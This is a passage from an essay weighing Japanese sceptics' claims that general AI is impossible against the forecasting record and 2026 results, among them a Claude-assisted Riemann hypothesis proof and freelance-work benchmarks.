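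Dreyfus's example shows how predictions based on AI's missed targets can go wrong. In 1972, in the first edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, he concluded that further significant progress in AI was "extremely unlikely". Like Matsuda, he relied on both that record and a philosophical belief, in his case that intelligent behaviour always involves human abilities that nobody can program. Twenty-five years later a computer beat the world chess champion, and programs now prove important theorems. Simon and Newell's predictions about chess and mathematics came true later than they had forecast, and their prediction about psychology still hasn't come true.

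Dreyfus's defenders can say that he was attacking one method, writing explicit rules for handling symbols, which did stall. Deep learning succeeded largely by giving that method up, since nobody writes the rules that a neural network follows. On this reading, Dreyfus was a perceptive critic of the AI of his day. But his forecast covered the whole field, and it failed because the weakness of one method was little evidence about the next. The same caution applies to anyone who inferred from the limits of deep learning around 2018 or 2020 that general AI was out of reach.

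The history of missed deadlines is also weaker evidence than the argument needs. It is a good reason to distrust the year 2045 but a poor reason to say "never", because a predicted event can still happen late, as it did when a computer became chess champion 29 years after the deadline. Some forecasts have also been too cautious. In August 2021 forecasters working for the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt expected the best program to solve about 13 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. By then, Google's program Minerva could solve 50 per cent.

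By then some Japanese researchers had noticed that the cycle of boom and winter was not repeating. Satoshi Kurihara of Keio University wrote in *AI脅威論の正体と人とAIとの共生* ("The True Nature of the AI Threat and the Coexistence of People and AI") that the third boom was calming down, but that AI seemed to be spreading steadily through society without a winter. The practical uses that Kukita had pointed to in 2017 help explain this. They bring in money and data, so research no longer has to stop when the larger hopes fail.

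### The record at the end of 2026

It is unclear whether ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, changed Matsuda's position, because no article, talk, interview or later book in which Matsuda discusses generative AI has been found.

In November 2026 Anthropic's AI, Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, and the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof by computer in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This counts heavily against the view that a program without a living body can't do original intellectual work at the highest level, but no proof could bear on the claim that such a program understands nothing. Konno, who wrote that same month that people would remember 2026 as the year AI's effect on mathematics crossed a threshold, made a similar distinction. He sees little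 meaning in accumulating verified facts that no human being understands. He also expects that once AI has answered the questions people already had, those with the richest bodily experience of mathematics will lead the field, which is a forecast about performance and could turn out to be false.

General AI is better tested by ordinary work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5 per cent. Thirteen months later Anthropic (2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3 per cent. Most projects still fell short, but the rise is evidence against any claim that general AI is impossible or has stalled. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six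 recent models on its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. This is the result most favourable to Matsuda. In research the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. One would predict these failures if only a being with needs can judge what matters, and self-improving AI would have to do this sort of work. But many new graduates, who do have needs, fail in the same ways. The failures would support Matsuda's premise only if they persisted while the models improved at everything else.

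In 2023 Suzuki thought that autonomous artificial agents with human-like intelligence were still some time away. The freelance results suggest that useful agents arrived soon after. They don't show an intelligence explosion, because an agent that can finish a client's project can't necessarily design a better successor.

### Nishigaki and Kanade

Among Japanese sceptics, Toru Nishigaki is closest to Matsuda. Katsuya Yamamoto, reviewing Nishigaki's *AI Genron*, describes it as a technical and philosophical inquiry into what AI is, what it can and can't do, and what its goals are. In Yamamoto's account, people must settle these questions before they can foresee the society AI will bring. Nishigaki's wider work builds on autopoiesis, the theory that a living thing continually produces the parts it is made of. A computer, by contrast, follows rules that come from outside it, so for Nishigaki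 meaning exists only for living things. Matsuda draws the same line between living things and computers.

Nishigaki also explains why people believe in the singularity, tracing the belief to Western monotheism and its idea of a perfect intelligence above the human world. Matsumoto's title, "The Day AI Becomes God", fits this explanation. But Matsumoto and Takuya Matsuda also gave reasons unrelated to religion, such as the pace of computing and the exhaustion of resources, and the history of the idea doesn't affect whether those reasons are sound. Nishigaki's explanation is therefore useful only after someone has shown on other grounds that the belief is mistaken.

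The roboticist Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University holds the opposite view, that AI will surpass people. He and Matsuda both trained at Kyoto University, where Kanade wrote one of the first face recognition programs in the early 1970s. At its best, it identified 15 people out of 20. Face recognition is now reliable enough to unlock phones, so that weak early result was a poor guide to what machines would eventually do.

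If surpassing people means doing their work better, Kanade could be right even if Matsuda is right that the machines understand nothing. They would have to disagree only about work that a machine's lack of needs should affect, such as deciding which research question is worth the next five years.
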